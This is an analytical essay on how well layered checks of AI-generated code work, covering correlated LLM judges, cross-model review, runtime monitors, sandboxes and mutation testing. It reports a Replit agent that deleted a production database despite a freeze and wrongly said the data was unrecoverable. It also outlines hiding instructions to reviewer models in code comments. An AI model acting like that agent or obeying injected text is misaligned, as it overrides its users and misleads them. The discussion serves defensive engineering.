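For k = 9, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and the best single judge's was 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

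Models of a different design can repeat the errors too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing out any reasoning. The models judged material such as student essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. When one decision model, Jev, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. For the other decision model, the figures were 87% and 48%.

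This undermines a popular way to save money, in which a cheap judge handles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to an expensive judge. The approach did save money, but even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the human labels to choose the best cut-off for passing a case on, these combinations beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Some of the shared "errors" may only reflect a stricter marking convention, since most judges gave lower marks than the human raters. Such differences are less likely when a patch crashes, although the disputed Django labels show that they occur with code too.

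### Panels that review code

The Django study offers a small direct test, because every model reviewed the same patches. Shen and colleagues report how the verdicts of Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort overlapped on the 55 wrong patches:

| | Haiku rejects | Haiku accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus rejects | 22 | 7 | 29 |
| Opus accepts | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Total | 27 | 28 | 55 |

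Chained together, the two would accept 21 of the 55 wrong patches, or 38%. If their misses were independent, they would accept (26/55) × (28/55), or 24%. Their verdicts have a correlation of 0.57, so by Kohli's formula the pair is equivalent to about 1.3 independent reviewers.

Haiku is still good value as a second reviewer. It costs less than a cent per patch and catches five wrong patches that Opus accepts, at about $0.14 for each extra catch. It would also wrongly reject two to four of the 35 correct patches, on top of the two that Opus wrongly rejects. A second Opus review at high effort would catch only two more wrong patches and cost much more. Repeating the review at the same effort would probably add even less, since none of the 20 repeat verdicts changed.

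Differences between the patches explain most of the overlap. In an exploratory analysis, they accounted for 56% of the variation in whether a review caught the fault, while the choice of model and effort accounted for only 5%. The three models also reviewed three more patches at every effort level and accepted them in all 27 reviews, although two of the patches were wrong. When a patch's label is disputed, however, reviewers that all accept it may all be right.

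Other experiments merged the reviewers' comments instead of their verdicts. *SWR-Bench* (2025) used one or several models to produce up to ten reviews of a change, then combined them into one report with a further model call. This increased the share of real defects found more than it increased precision, the share of reported defects that were real. The paper names false positives as the main remaining problem.

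*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) concludes from 150 code changes that five models largely find the same bugs. All five reported something on 55 of the changes, and none did on 19. On the other 76, some models reported something and others didn't, so a second model could help more than the conclusion implies. The study's results for combined models are unreliable because they show the share of bugs found falling when a second model's findings are added to the first's, which is impossible if the combination keeps every finding. One of the three researchers works for a company whose reviewing prompt the study used.

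A stack can also catch more faults simply by flagging nearly everything. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) describes a system in which four agents look for security, correctness, performance and style problems. The security agent alone detected 65.7% of the vulnerable code samples, and the four together detected 82.7%, but they also flagged 85% of the safe samples. Because the system flags safe code at least as often as vulnerable code, its warnings don't help tell the two apart. The paper calls the system suitable for audits where a missed vulnerability is worse than an unnecessary review, but flagging 85% of all samples at random would work just as well.

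The order of the models matters when the second one can rewrite the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 contest problems and review each other's solutions without running the code. The reviewer returned either the original program or a corrected one.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
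| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review of GPT-5.5's programs turned 26 failures into passes and 5 passes into failures. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13. Claude's review of its own programs fixed 3 and broke 3. No reviewed result was better than Claude's without a reviewer, and the best mixed pair cost almost twice as much per problem ($0.44 against $0.23). A reviewer that could only reject programs would not have broken any, but it would have sent correct ones back.

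### Whether one unreliable judge can vouch for another

Some critics reject stacking on principle. They argue that a team that does not trust a model to write code has no reason to trust a similar model to approve it, and that if a third model checks the second, the team must then trust the third. Von Hippel, who wants proofs instead, doubts that using language models as judges solves anything when the judges may also contain backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

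Supporters can reply that an imperfect checker is still useful if it catches faults the others miss. Haiku accepts half of the wrong Django patches but catches some that Opus misses. Engineers constantly rely on this when they combine tests, compilers and human reviewers, all of which miss faults. The reply is sound for accidental mistakes, and the dispute then becomes about how many of the faults that pass the existing checks the new one catches, which can be measured.

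The reply is weaker if someone is trying to get bad code accepted. *The End of Code Review* warns that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewer in a comment or a variable name. Text that gets one model to approve the code may work on the others, and an attacker with access to the same models can keep revising it until all of them approve. Error rates measured on ordinary patches no longer apply in that case. This particular attack does not affect a proof checker or a monitor that enforces the refund limit, because neither follows instructions in comments.

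### Different evidence instead of more opinions

Agarwal's project shows that a unanimous panel can be wrong. He used groups of AI agents to look for security flaws in widely used software, and assigned some of them to refute the others' findings. The agents reported a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that would have let an attacker decrypt messages by observing how the program responds to malformed ones. Ten reviewers, including one based on a stronger model, all confirmed it. Then another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran a test that showed the flaw did not exist.

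The agents also unanimously dismissed a finding in lcms2, a colour management library, that was later revived and received an official vulnerability number. After the OpenSSL episode, Agarwal required a practical test before any security flaw was reported.

In one part of the project, a reviewer from a different model family found mistakes in 3 of 19 fixes that agents from the first family had approved. Over the whole project, however, it accounted for only about 3% of the rejected findings. Agarwal developed the procedure as he went along and did not remove the stages one at a time to measure what each contributed.

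Guo and colleagues compared the options more systematically in their study of weak reviewers, trying different reviewer models, more votes from each reviewer, and different evidence. Only the changes in evidence consistently improved the results. Their main experiments already took five votes per patch, but reviewers that had only an unchecked summary still falsely rejected many patches.

Executed tests help because their errors have different causes from a reviewer's. A reviewer may accept a faulty line because it looks like thousands of correct ones, but the result of running the line does not depend on how it looks. This advantage shrinks if a model bases the test on the same misreading as the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study in which the errors of model-written checks clustered around the same patterns, while people's errors were spread widely. It also describes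 a "popularity trap", in which models voting on possible solutions settle on the same plausible but wrong one.

Suppose the shop's only instruction for the refund service is "refund the price plus tax". Three reviewers may all accept the use of today's tax rate, and a fourth given the same instruction probably will too. A test that simulates buying the jacket before the rate change and returning it afterwards, then checks for a $120 refund, would expose defect C on the first run. A reviewer with access to the tax authority's guidance might also expose it, as might an accountant who reads one sample refund. Each adds information that the first three reviewers lacked, but someone has to decide to supply it.

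## Deciding what happens when a check fires

If an accountant finds the $119 refund in a sample, the customer is still a dollar short until someone corrects the payment. Detection prevents harm only if a response comes in time. For a fault that does harm at a steady rate:

loss = harm per hour × (hours to detect + hours to respond)

Suppose defect B overpays 50 customers an hour by $20 each, costing the shop $1,000 an hour. If a nightly log check finds the fault after 12 hours and the repair takes another two, the shop loses $14,000. If an alarm goes off after five minutes and an engineer switches refunds off 25 minutes later, it loses $500. A monitor that blocks each excess refund prevents the loss.

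### Six possible responses

The table lists the main responses from least to most intrusive, applied to the second $60 refund on a $100 payment.

| Response | Effect on the second refund | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | The money goes out | Someone reads the log while the harm is still reversible |
| Alert a person | The money goes out unless the person is very quick | The person notices, understands the alert and has the authority to act |
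| Block it | No money goes out | The check runs before the action, and the program can handle a refusal |
| Alter it | The customer gets $40 | The monitor can work out a correct replacement |
| Stop the program | Nobody gets a refund until it restarts | Stopping is safe |
| Return to the previous version | The old code handles later refunds | The old version works, and works with the current data |

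Engineers often test a new rule by only logging violations, because a false alarm then affects no customers. But the check still uses computing time. In July 2019, the internet company Cloudflare released a firewall rule in a mode that recorded suspicious traffic without blocking it. The rule contained an inefficient search pattern that overloaded the processors on Cloudflare's servers worldwide. According to the company's account, many of the websites it serves were unavailable for about 27 minutes.

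An alert can fail because nobody reads it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described such a case in its 2013 order against Knight Capital, a trading firm. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error in the firm's order-routing software. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. When trading began, the software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

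### Blocking or altering an action

To block an action, a monitor has to evaluate it before it takes effect. In their simulated medical evacuations, Kekatos and colleagues try each of the agent's proposed calls on a copy of the simulated world, and carry it out only if the result breaks no rule. A planner that ignored the rules reached a forbidden state in most missions without this shield and in none with it. Four out of five missions in which the shield refused a call still ended in an acceptable outcome. The checks took microseconds. A real refund service would be harder to protect this way, because the shop has no exact copy of the payment provider to try a refund on.

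Schneider's monitors, described earlier, can only stop the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Edit Automata*, gave monitors more options. An *edit automaton* is a state machine placed between a program and the outside world. For each action the program attempts, it can let the action through, suppress it or insert other actions, and it then updates its state. Two such machines could enforce the refund limit as follows:

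| Attempted action | Balance before | Output with suppression only | Output with insertion too |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay $100 | $0 | pay $100 | pay $100 |
| refund $60 | $100 | refund $60 | refund $60 |
| refund $60 | $40 | nothing | refund $40 |

Ligatti and colleagues require an enforcing monitor to be *sound* and *transparent*. A monitor is sound if its output always satisfies the property. It is transparent if it leaves the effect of the program's actions unchanged whenever those actions already satisfy the property. A monitor that suppressed every refund would be sound but not transparent.

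Both machines in the table meet these requirements, but neither necessarily refunds the right amount. If a customer returned goods worth $60 and the service accidentally sent the refund twice, the second refund should be $0, so inserting a $40 refund costs the shop $40. The refund limit determines only which totals are too high. To choose the correct replacement, the monitor also needs a rule for what the shop owes.

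An edit automaton can also hold an action back until a later one makes it acceptable. Suppose the shop requires an accounting entry for every refund, and the service sends the money first and writes the entry afterwards. The run breaks the rule between the two steps, so a monitor that can only stop the program would have to stop it at the refund. An edit automaton suppresses the refund, waits for the entry and then releases both. This lets it enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

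The theory is harder to apply when an action returns a result. A refund call normally returns a confirmation number. If the service needs this number to write the accounting entry, it will wait for the refund while the monitor waits for the entry. Suppressing the refund causes a similar problem. If the monitor returns a false confirmation, the service will tell the customer that the money is on its way. If it returns an error, the service may retry indefinitely, unless its developer planned for refusals.

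### Blocking good traffic

A false alarm does more harm when a monitor blocks actions than when it only logs them, because it refuses a customer's request instead of just wasting an engineer's time. Suppose a developer renames the payment event and forgets to update the monitor. The monitor then receives no payment events, so every balance stays at zero and it blocks every refund. Customers experience an outage even though the refund service is working.

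Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on how often the alarms are right. If q is the share of alarms that are real, H the harm from letting a faulty action through and G the harm from refusing a good one, blocking does less harm than only logging if:

qH > (1 − q)G

In the earlier anomaly detection example, only 9 of 1,009 alarms were real. Blocking those requests would reduce total harm only if a faulty request did more than 111 times as much harm as refusing a good one. A shop could reasonably log those alarms but block requests that exceed the refund limit, since false alarms should be rare for that check.

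The team also has to decide what happens when the monitor crashes. The monitor can *fail open*, which lets refunds through unchecked, or *fail closed*, which stops them all. Failing closed is better for large, irreversible transfers, but it makes the service depend on two programs instead of one.

### Stopping the program

Stopping a system when a check fires helps only if the system is safe once stopped. On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) held departing flights nationwide on the ground as a precaution after a technical problem, according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Planes on the ground could wait, but those already in the air had to keep flying until they could land. More than 4,000 landed without incident, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*).

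The first Ariane 5 rocket had no such safe state. It broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The inquiry board's report, published that July, traces the failure through these steps:

1. Software in the guidance unit tried to convert a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, which had much lower horizontal velocities early in flight. On Ariane 5, the number was too large.
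2. The unit detected the error. Its specification required it to report any such failure, save the details and shut down its processor.
3. The main computer could not switch to the backup unit, which ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.
4. The main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply, started to break apart and destroyed itself.

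The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. If the unit had ignored the error and continued, the rocket would probably have flown on. The board concluded that the decision to shut down the processor finally proved fatal. The designers had assumed that errors would come from random hardware faults, for which switching to a backup is sensible, but a software fault affects both units at once. The board recommended that sensors such as the guidance unit keep sending their best available data.

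The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected partly to limit the processor's workload and partly because they believed the values either could not grow large enough to cause an error or had a wide safety margin. So the shutdown was a programmed response to an error the engineers considered impossible in a correctly working unit.

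Automatic responses can also spread a fault, as rerouting did in the Microsoft outage of November 2026. Moving traffic away from failed servers works when a few fail for unrelated reasons, but not when the extra load triggers the same defect in the remaining servers.

### Returning to the previous version

Restoring the previous version is often the quickest repair because nobody has to understand the fault first, but that version has to be safe under current conditions. At Knight Capital, a technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers. On the eighth, which still had the old code, a reused setting activated an obsolete function that kept sending orders. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the other seven. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order, this made the problem worse because those servers then ran the obsolete function too.

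Returning to an earlier version restores the program but doesn't undo what it has already done. If the service has overpaid 500 customers, the shop can ask for the money back, but some will have spent it or will refuse. One solution is to delay the irreversible step. If the shop holds each refund for an hour, an alarm within that hour can still cancel the payment, though every customer waits longer. A database can similarly mark records as deleted and erase them a month later.

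An incident in July 2025 shows why such a safeguard matters. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted his production database, even though he had told it to make no further changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in his own post and called it unacceptable. The agent wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin later tried the restore function anyway and reported that it worked. The data was recoverable only because a copy existed outside the agent's reach, and Lemkin might have lost it for good if he had accepted the agent's answer.

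Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to the model and did not restrict what the agent could do. In *Rethinking Autonomy*, Navneet and Chandra (2025) attribute the incident partly to excessive permissions, poor separation between test and production systems, and the lack of human approval for critical operations. They also warn against treating the agent's claim that it "panicked" as a sign of human-like understanding. Masad said that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from production databases. This prevents an agent working on a new version from deleting live data.

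### The outages of November 2026

When a tool finds a security flaw, developers usually patch it, but the patch can also cause an outage. In mid-November 2026, Microsoft, the FAA, several large banks, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) all had failures within a week. Many commentators blamed the failures on rushed patches for flaws that AI tools had found. The evidence for this varies from case to case.

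Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the failure of the NSA's classified network to patches for PHP, a programming language that runs many websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*). Multiple sources gave the same explanation, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", which could include patching.

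The best evidence about the banks comes from Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, who said that real-time security patching in response to AI was causing recent glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). The claim that both the banks and the NSA were fixing AI-found flaws comes from less direct sources. One is a Washington Sun report that relies on three unnamed people familiar with private talks in Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Another is a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*).

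The other outages have different explanations. Microsoft blames a defect that had been dormant since July. The FAA attributes its ground stop to an equipment problem during a network upgrade (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*). Two sites flooded the network with data, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*. Apple's services failed after an internal update (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). Clayton told Congress that these were separate outages associated with maintenance and technical changes, and officials found no sign of an attack.

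The reports blame patches meant to fix flaws found by AI, not code written by AI. It is also unclear whether individual patches were faulty or there were too many at once. The Washington Sun's sources said the patches had temporarily overwhelmed the systems.

Companies are under pressure to patch quickly. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive quoted in the article, said that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

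A slower response is also risky, because attackers have similar AI tools and can exploit a flaw while its patch is still being tested. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. Companies could reduce the rush by patching the most dangerous flaws first. Of the 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. But nobody can be sure which ones attackers will choose next.

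### Limiting damage when no check fires

All of these responses start with an alarm. For faults that cause no alarm, a team can only limit how much damage the program can do.

In a *gradual release*, a new version first handles a small share of the traffic, and the team increases that share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose each faulty refund costs c dollars, the fault would occur λ times an hour at full traffic, and the new version handles a share s of the traffic. If the team recognises the problem after k faulty refunds and then needs r hours to switch the new version off, the expected loss is:

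loss = c(k + sλr)

With c = $20, λ = 50, k = 10 and r = 4, a full release loses $4,200, while a release to 1% of customers loses $240. But the smaller release takes about 20 hours to produce ten faulty refunds, compared with 12 minutes for the full one. A team that expands the release after half a day would probably do so before recognising the problem.

A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike showed the danger of releasing to everyone at once. CrowdStrike sent the update to its customers' Windows computers on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many could not start normally to receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for this kind of update.

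A gradual release cannot reveal a fault whose trigger has not yet occurred. Microsoft's servers ran for months with their defect, and a refund service with defect C could pass every stage of a release if the tax rate stayed the same throughout. Releasing an urgent security patch gradually also leaves the remaining computers exposed for longer.

A *spending limit* caps the loss, whatever its cause. If the shop normally refunds $3,000 a day, it could require human approval once the day's total passes $5,000. This works even if nobody thought of partial refunds or tax rates. But the limit still allows up to $5,000 of wrong refunds every day, and correct refunds could exceed it after a recall of a popular product. It also doesn't help customers who are refunded too little.

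### Permitting only listed actions

A *sandbox* restricts what a program can access. In its strictest form, it allows only the actions on a list and blocks everything else. The refund service might be allowed to read payments, add refund records and contact the payment provider. If it tried to delete the payments table or connect to an unknown server, the sandbox would block the attempt, even if nobody had anticipated that failure.

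This requires an engineer to list in advance what the program legitimately does, rather than what could go wrong. The list of legitimate actions is usually shorter, and a mistake in it is easier to notice because a missing permission causes a visible refusal. But an engineer tired of refusals may grant far more access than the program needs. The list also has to change with the program, and a coding agent that can edit its own permissions is not really restricted.

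The slowdown depends on the type of sandbox. Google's gVisor intercepts a program's requests to the operating system and handles most of them in a separate layer. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young and colleagues, 2019) found that simple system calls took 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container, large downloads took 2.8 times as long, and opening files took 216 times as long. Google has improved gVisor since then, so these figures are probably too high for current versions. The delay would hardly affect a refund service that rarely opens files, but it might noticeably slow a coding agent that searches thousands of them.

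Amazon's Firecracker runs each workload in its own small virtual machine. Agache and colleagues report in *Firecracker* (2020) that such a machine can start running an application in about 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead. These measurements cover only the isolation, and someone still has to decide which files, servers and credentials are available inside the machine.

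No sandbox would catch defects A, B or C, because the service needs permission to read payments and send refunds, and the defects arise in how it uses that permission. Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. Kekatos and colleagues describe an evacuation agent that requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the notes in the cargo manifest, and then sends the aircraft across. Together, these calls misuse the medical emblem. The paper's monitor blocks the last call because it tracks the earlier ones and checks the notes as well as the cargo field. It can do so only because someone had already written a rule that an aircraft with this marking may carry nothing outside its medical function.

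## Measuring what the checks miss

Spending limits and sandboxes reduce the harm from faults that no check detects, but a team also needs to know roughly how many such faults there are. The alarm log doesn't help because it lists only what the checks caught. If no customer complains, a shop with defect C has the same log as a shop without it. A team can estimate its misses indirectly by planting faults, counting requests that ran without a failure, or studying past incidents.

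### Planting known faults

In *mutation testing*, a tool makes small changes to a program, such as replacing "≤" with "<", and runs the tests on each altered copy, or *mutant*. *Fault injection* uses similar changes to study the whole running system. According to *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), such studies follow a fault from its activation to its detection, containment and reporting. To judge a set of monitors, a team could proceed as follows:

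1. Make one small change in a copy of the program that is connected to a stand-in for the payment provider.
2. Send the copy requests that reach the changed code, with every check switched on.
3. Record which checks raise an alarm and whether the alarm reaches a person.
4. Discard changes that leave the program's behaviour the same, and calculate what share of the rest the checks caught.

Suppose the shop has repaired its refund service and monitors two rules: every request gets a reply within 30 seconds, and refunds never exceed the payment. The test requests include repeated partial refunds and a return made after the tax rate was cut.

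| Planted change | Effect | Caught by |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the check for a missing field | The service crashes | Reply deadline |
| Stop subtracting refunds from the balance | Refunds can exceed the payment | Refund limit |
| Remove the comparison with the balance | Refunds can exceed the payment | Refund limit |
| Replace "amount ≤ balance" with "amount < balance" | The service refuses full refunds | Nothing |
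| Use today's tax rate | The customer gets $119 instead of $120 | Nothing |
| Replace "amount ≤ balance" with "balance ≥ amount" | None | Not counted |

The monitors caught three of five faults, or 60%. With so few faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Planting more faults narrows the range, but the score still depends on which faults the team chooses. If the team added ten more faults that cause crashes, the same monitors would catch 13 of 15, or 87%.

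The last row of the table is an *equivalent mutant*, a change with no effect on behaviour. No program can identify all equivalent mutants. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) leaves them in the count because they are usually a negligible share of all mutants, but they can be a large share of the mutants that no check catches, as in the FlyCatcher study.

A team can also use planted faults to find gaps in its checks rather than to calculate a score. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates faults related to one concern, such as privacy, looks for ones that existing tests miss, and writes tests to catch them. From 10,795 classes of Android code, it produced 9,095 faults and 571 tests. In trials, engineers on Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests but judged only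 36% relevant to privacy. The refund team could similarly plant every fault it can think of that makes a refund too small.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers at Google had fixed (*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, 2021). They planted small changes in the lines affected by each fix. They called a planted change *coupled* to the bug if the old tests missed it and the tests that came with the fix caught it. A developer who had written a test for such a change might have prevented the real bug.

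They found at least one coupled change for 1,043 of the bugs (70%). In normal use, Google's tool tries only one change per line and shows developers at most seven per file, so it would probably prevent a smaller share of the bugs.

Petrović and colleagues inspected 50 of the bugs that had no coupled change. A stronger or additional kind of change might have worked for 27 of them. No obvious kind exists for the other 23, which included subtle configuration errors and mistakes in the specification. Planted changes can show whether tests would catch a badly implemented algorithm, but not whether the developer chose the right one. If the sample is typical, the method cannot cover about 14% of all the bugs. Defect C is close to this group because a tool that swaps operators would not produce it, although an engineer who knows that the purchase date matters could easily plant it.

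Language models can write more realistic faults. Wang and colleagues' tool searches 130,000 real bugs for ones in similar code and gives them to the model as examples. In one case, the model changed a charting program to count columns where it should have counted rows. For 92.6% of 1,991 real Java bugs, tests that exposed the real bug also caught planted faults, compared with 57.9% and 32.0% for two earlier methods that use language models. The planted faults were still far from copies of the real bugs, averaging 0.38 on a scale where 1 means that both make exactly the same tests fail.

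Bugs that a model plants on purpose also differ from those it makes by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 either insert a bug deliberately or add a new feature, and kept the attempts that broke existing tests. The accidental bugs covered a wider range of types, much like bugs in human edits. They were also harder to repair, with the same model fixing 41% of them and 55% of the deliberate ones.

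The changes with accidental bugs touched 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for the changes with deliberate bugs. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 4.2 files include all the code for the new feature. Every bug in the collection broke a test, so the study contains no silent bugs. A team could copy the method to get realistic faults for its own program, but to find silent ones it would first need a way to recognise them.

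*WitnessGym* (2026) offers more favourable evidence for planting, as its planted bugs were difficult to distinguish from historical ones in blinded comparisons. But a planted bug can look realistic in the source code and still be much easier or harder for a monitor to detect than a real one.

Testing a checker on real bugs avoids the question of whether artificial bugs resemble them. *PyResBugs* (2025) contains 5,007 pairs of faulty and corrected Python code, based on bugs that people found after release. But lists of known bugs are incomplete. When coding agents searched for bugs in the *PROBE* (2026) study, most of their apparent false alarms were real bugs missing from the reference list. The agents tended to report local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic, while the projects' maintainers had more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs and errors in the public interface. A team that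 scores a checker only against bugs its own staff have fixed will therefore overcount false alarms and may overlook whole types of bug.

### Running without a failure

A team can also draw conclusions from the absence of failures:

1. Choose one version of the program and decide what counts as a failure.
2. Run it on n requests that are representative of real use.
3. If none fails, calculate the highest failure rate that is still plausible.

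The limit follows from the same formula as the waiting times for sampled checks. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate p at which n independent requests would have only a 5% chance of all succeeding:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To claim fewer than one failure in a million requests, a team therefore needs about 3 million requests without a failure. At 10,000 requests a day, this takes 300 days. A single failure in that time raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

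The result holds only if the requests are representative and independent. A year of refunds at a constant tax rate provides no evidence about refunds after the rate changes, and a million copies of one request provide hardly more evidence than a single copy.

The limit also assumes that the team recognises every failure. If its checks detect a share d of failures, the limit becomes 3/(dn), which is 5/n when d = 60%. For a fault like defect C, d can be zero, and then the team cannot set a limit however many requests pass without a detected failure.

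A check that recognizes more kinds of mistake can be more useful than one that covers more requests. If an accountant fully checks 300 randomly chosen refunds and finds no mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. This limit is loose, but it covers every kind of mistake the accountant would notice, including kinds the shop doesn't monitor for.

### Why nobody can demonstrate very high reliability this way

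Some systems need far lower failure rates than a refund service. A common requirement for passenger aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years.

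They calculated what an observer can conclude from t₀ hours without a failure. Suppose that failures occur at an unknown constant rate λ and that the observer initially considers all rates equally plausible. After t₀ quiet hours, the observer's probability density for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀), which gives:

P(no failure for another t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. Setting t = t₀ gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer needs a billion hours of evidence, or about 114,000 years. Many copies running in parallel would shorten the wait, but not to a practical length before the first flight.

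A program needs less testing if the observer already has good reason to trust it. But Littlewood and Strigini show that to expect a million hours without a failure after testing for only a thousand, the observer must have expected close to a million before the test. A good record with earlier projects gives only limited support for such a belief. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes.

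Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the difficulty either. In one military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 6,380 units to 74,364, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 units to 1,054. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In data that Littlewood and Strigini cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

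Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion from work at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They find that measuring the reliability of life-critical software would take an excessive amount of testing, and that statistical models of improvement during debugging do not avoid this problem. They also find that combining separately written programs does not avoid it, because the programs' failures overlap.

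These results concern extreme reliability requirements and don't rule out more modest claims. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. For safety-critical software, British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s accepted no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim at that limit takes about 30,000 representative demands, which is a realistic number of tests.

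Frequent code changes make even modest reliability claims hard to support. A repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by that repair. If a coding agent rewrites the refund service every two days, each version handles only 20,000 requests. Even if none fails, the upper limit on that version's failure rate is 3/20,000, or 150 in a million. The team cannot simply add up requests from different versions, because the newest version may contain a fault that none of the others had.

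Some of the evidence can remain valid after a change if the change cannot affect the code that the evidence is about. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping safety-critical functions in separate, simple parts. The shop could put the refund limit in a small component that the agent is not allowed to edit. The component's record would then remain valid while the agent rewrites the rest of the code, as long as the component keeps receiving similar requests.

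### Estimating behaviour that has not appeared yet

A program may run without failures because only a small part of its possible behaviour has appeared so far. The rate at which new behaviour still appears helps estimate how much remains unseen. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet found. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to software, mainly to *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program many automatically generated inputs.

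A "species" here is a kind of behaviour, such as a particular path through the code. If n inputs have produced f₁ species that appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input produces a new species is:

U = f₁ / n

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimate while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. We can see why it works by removing one of the n inputs at random. The removed input's behaviour would be new to the rest only if no other input produced it. This is true of f₁ of the n inputs, so the probability is f₁/n.

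If 10,000 refund requests have followed 40 different paths through the code, five of them only once, the chance that the next request follows a new path is about 5/10,000, or one in 2,000. If each path had been seen hundreds of times, the estimate would be zero, although rarer paths could still exist. The guaranteed accuracy is also poor for such small probabilities. *STADS* cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/n, which for 10,000 requests allows a typical error of up to one percentage point, 20 times the one-in-2,000 estimate. In practice, the estimate is usually much more accurate than that.

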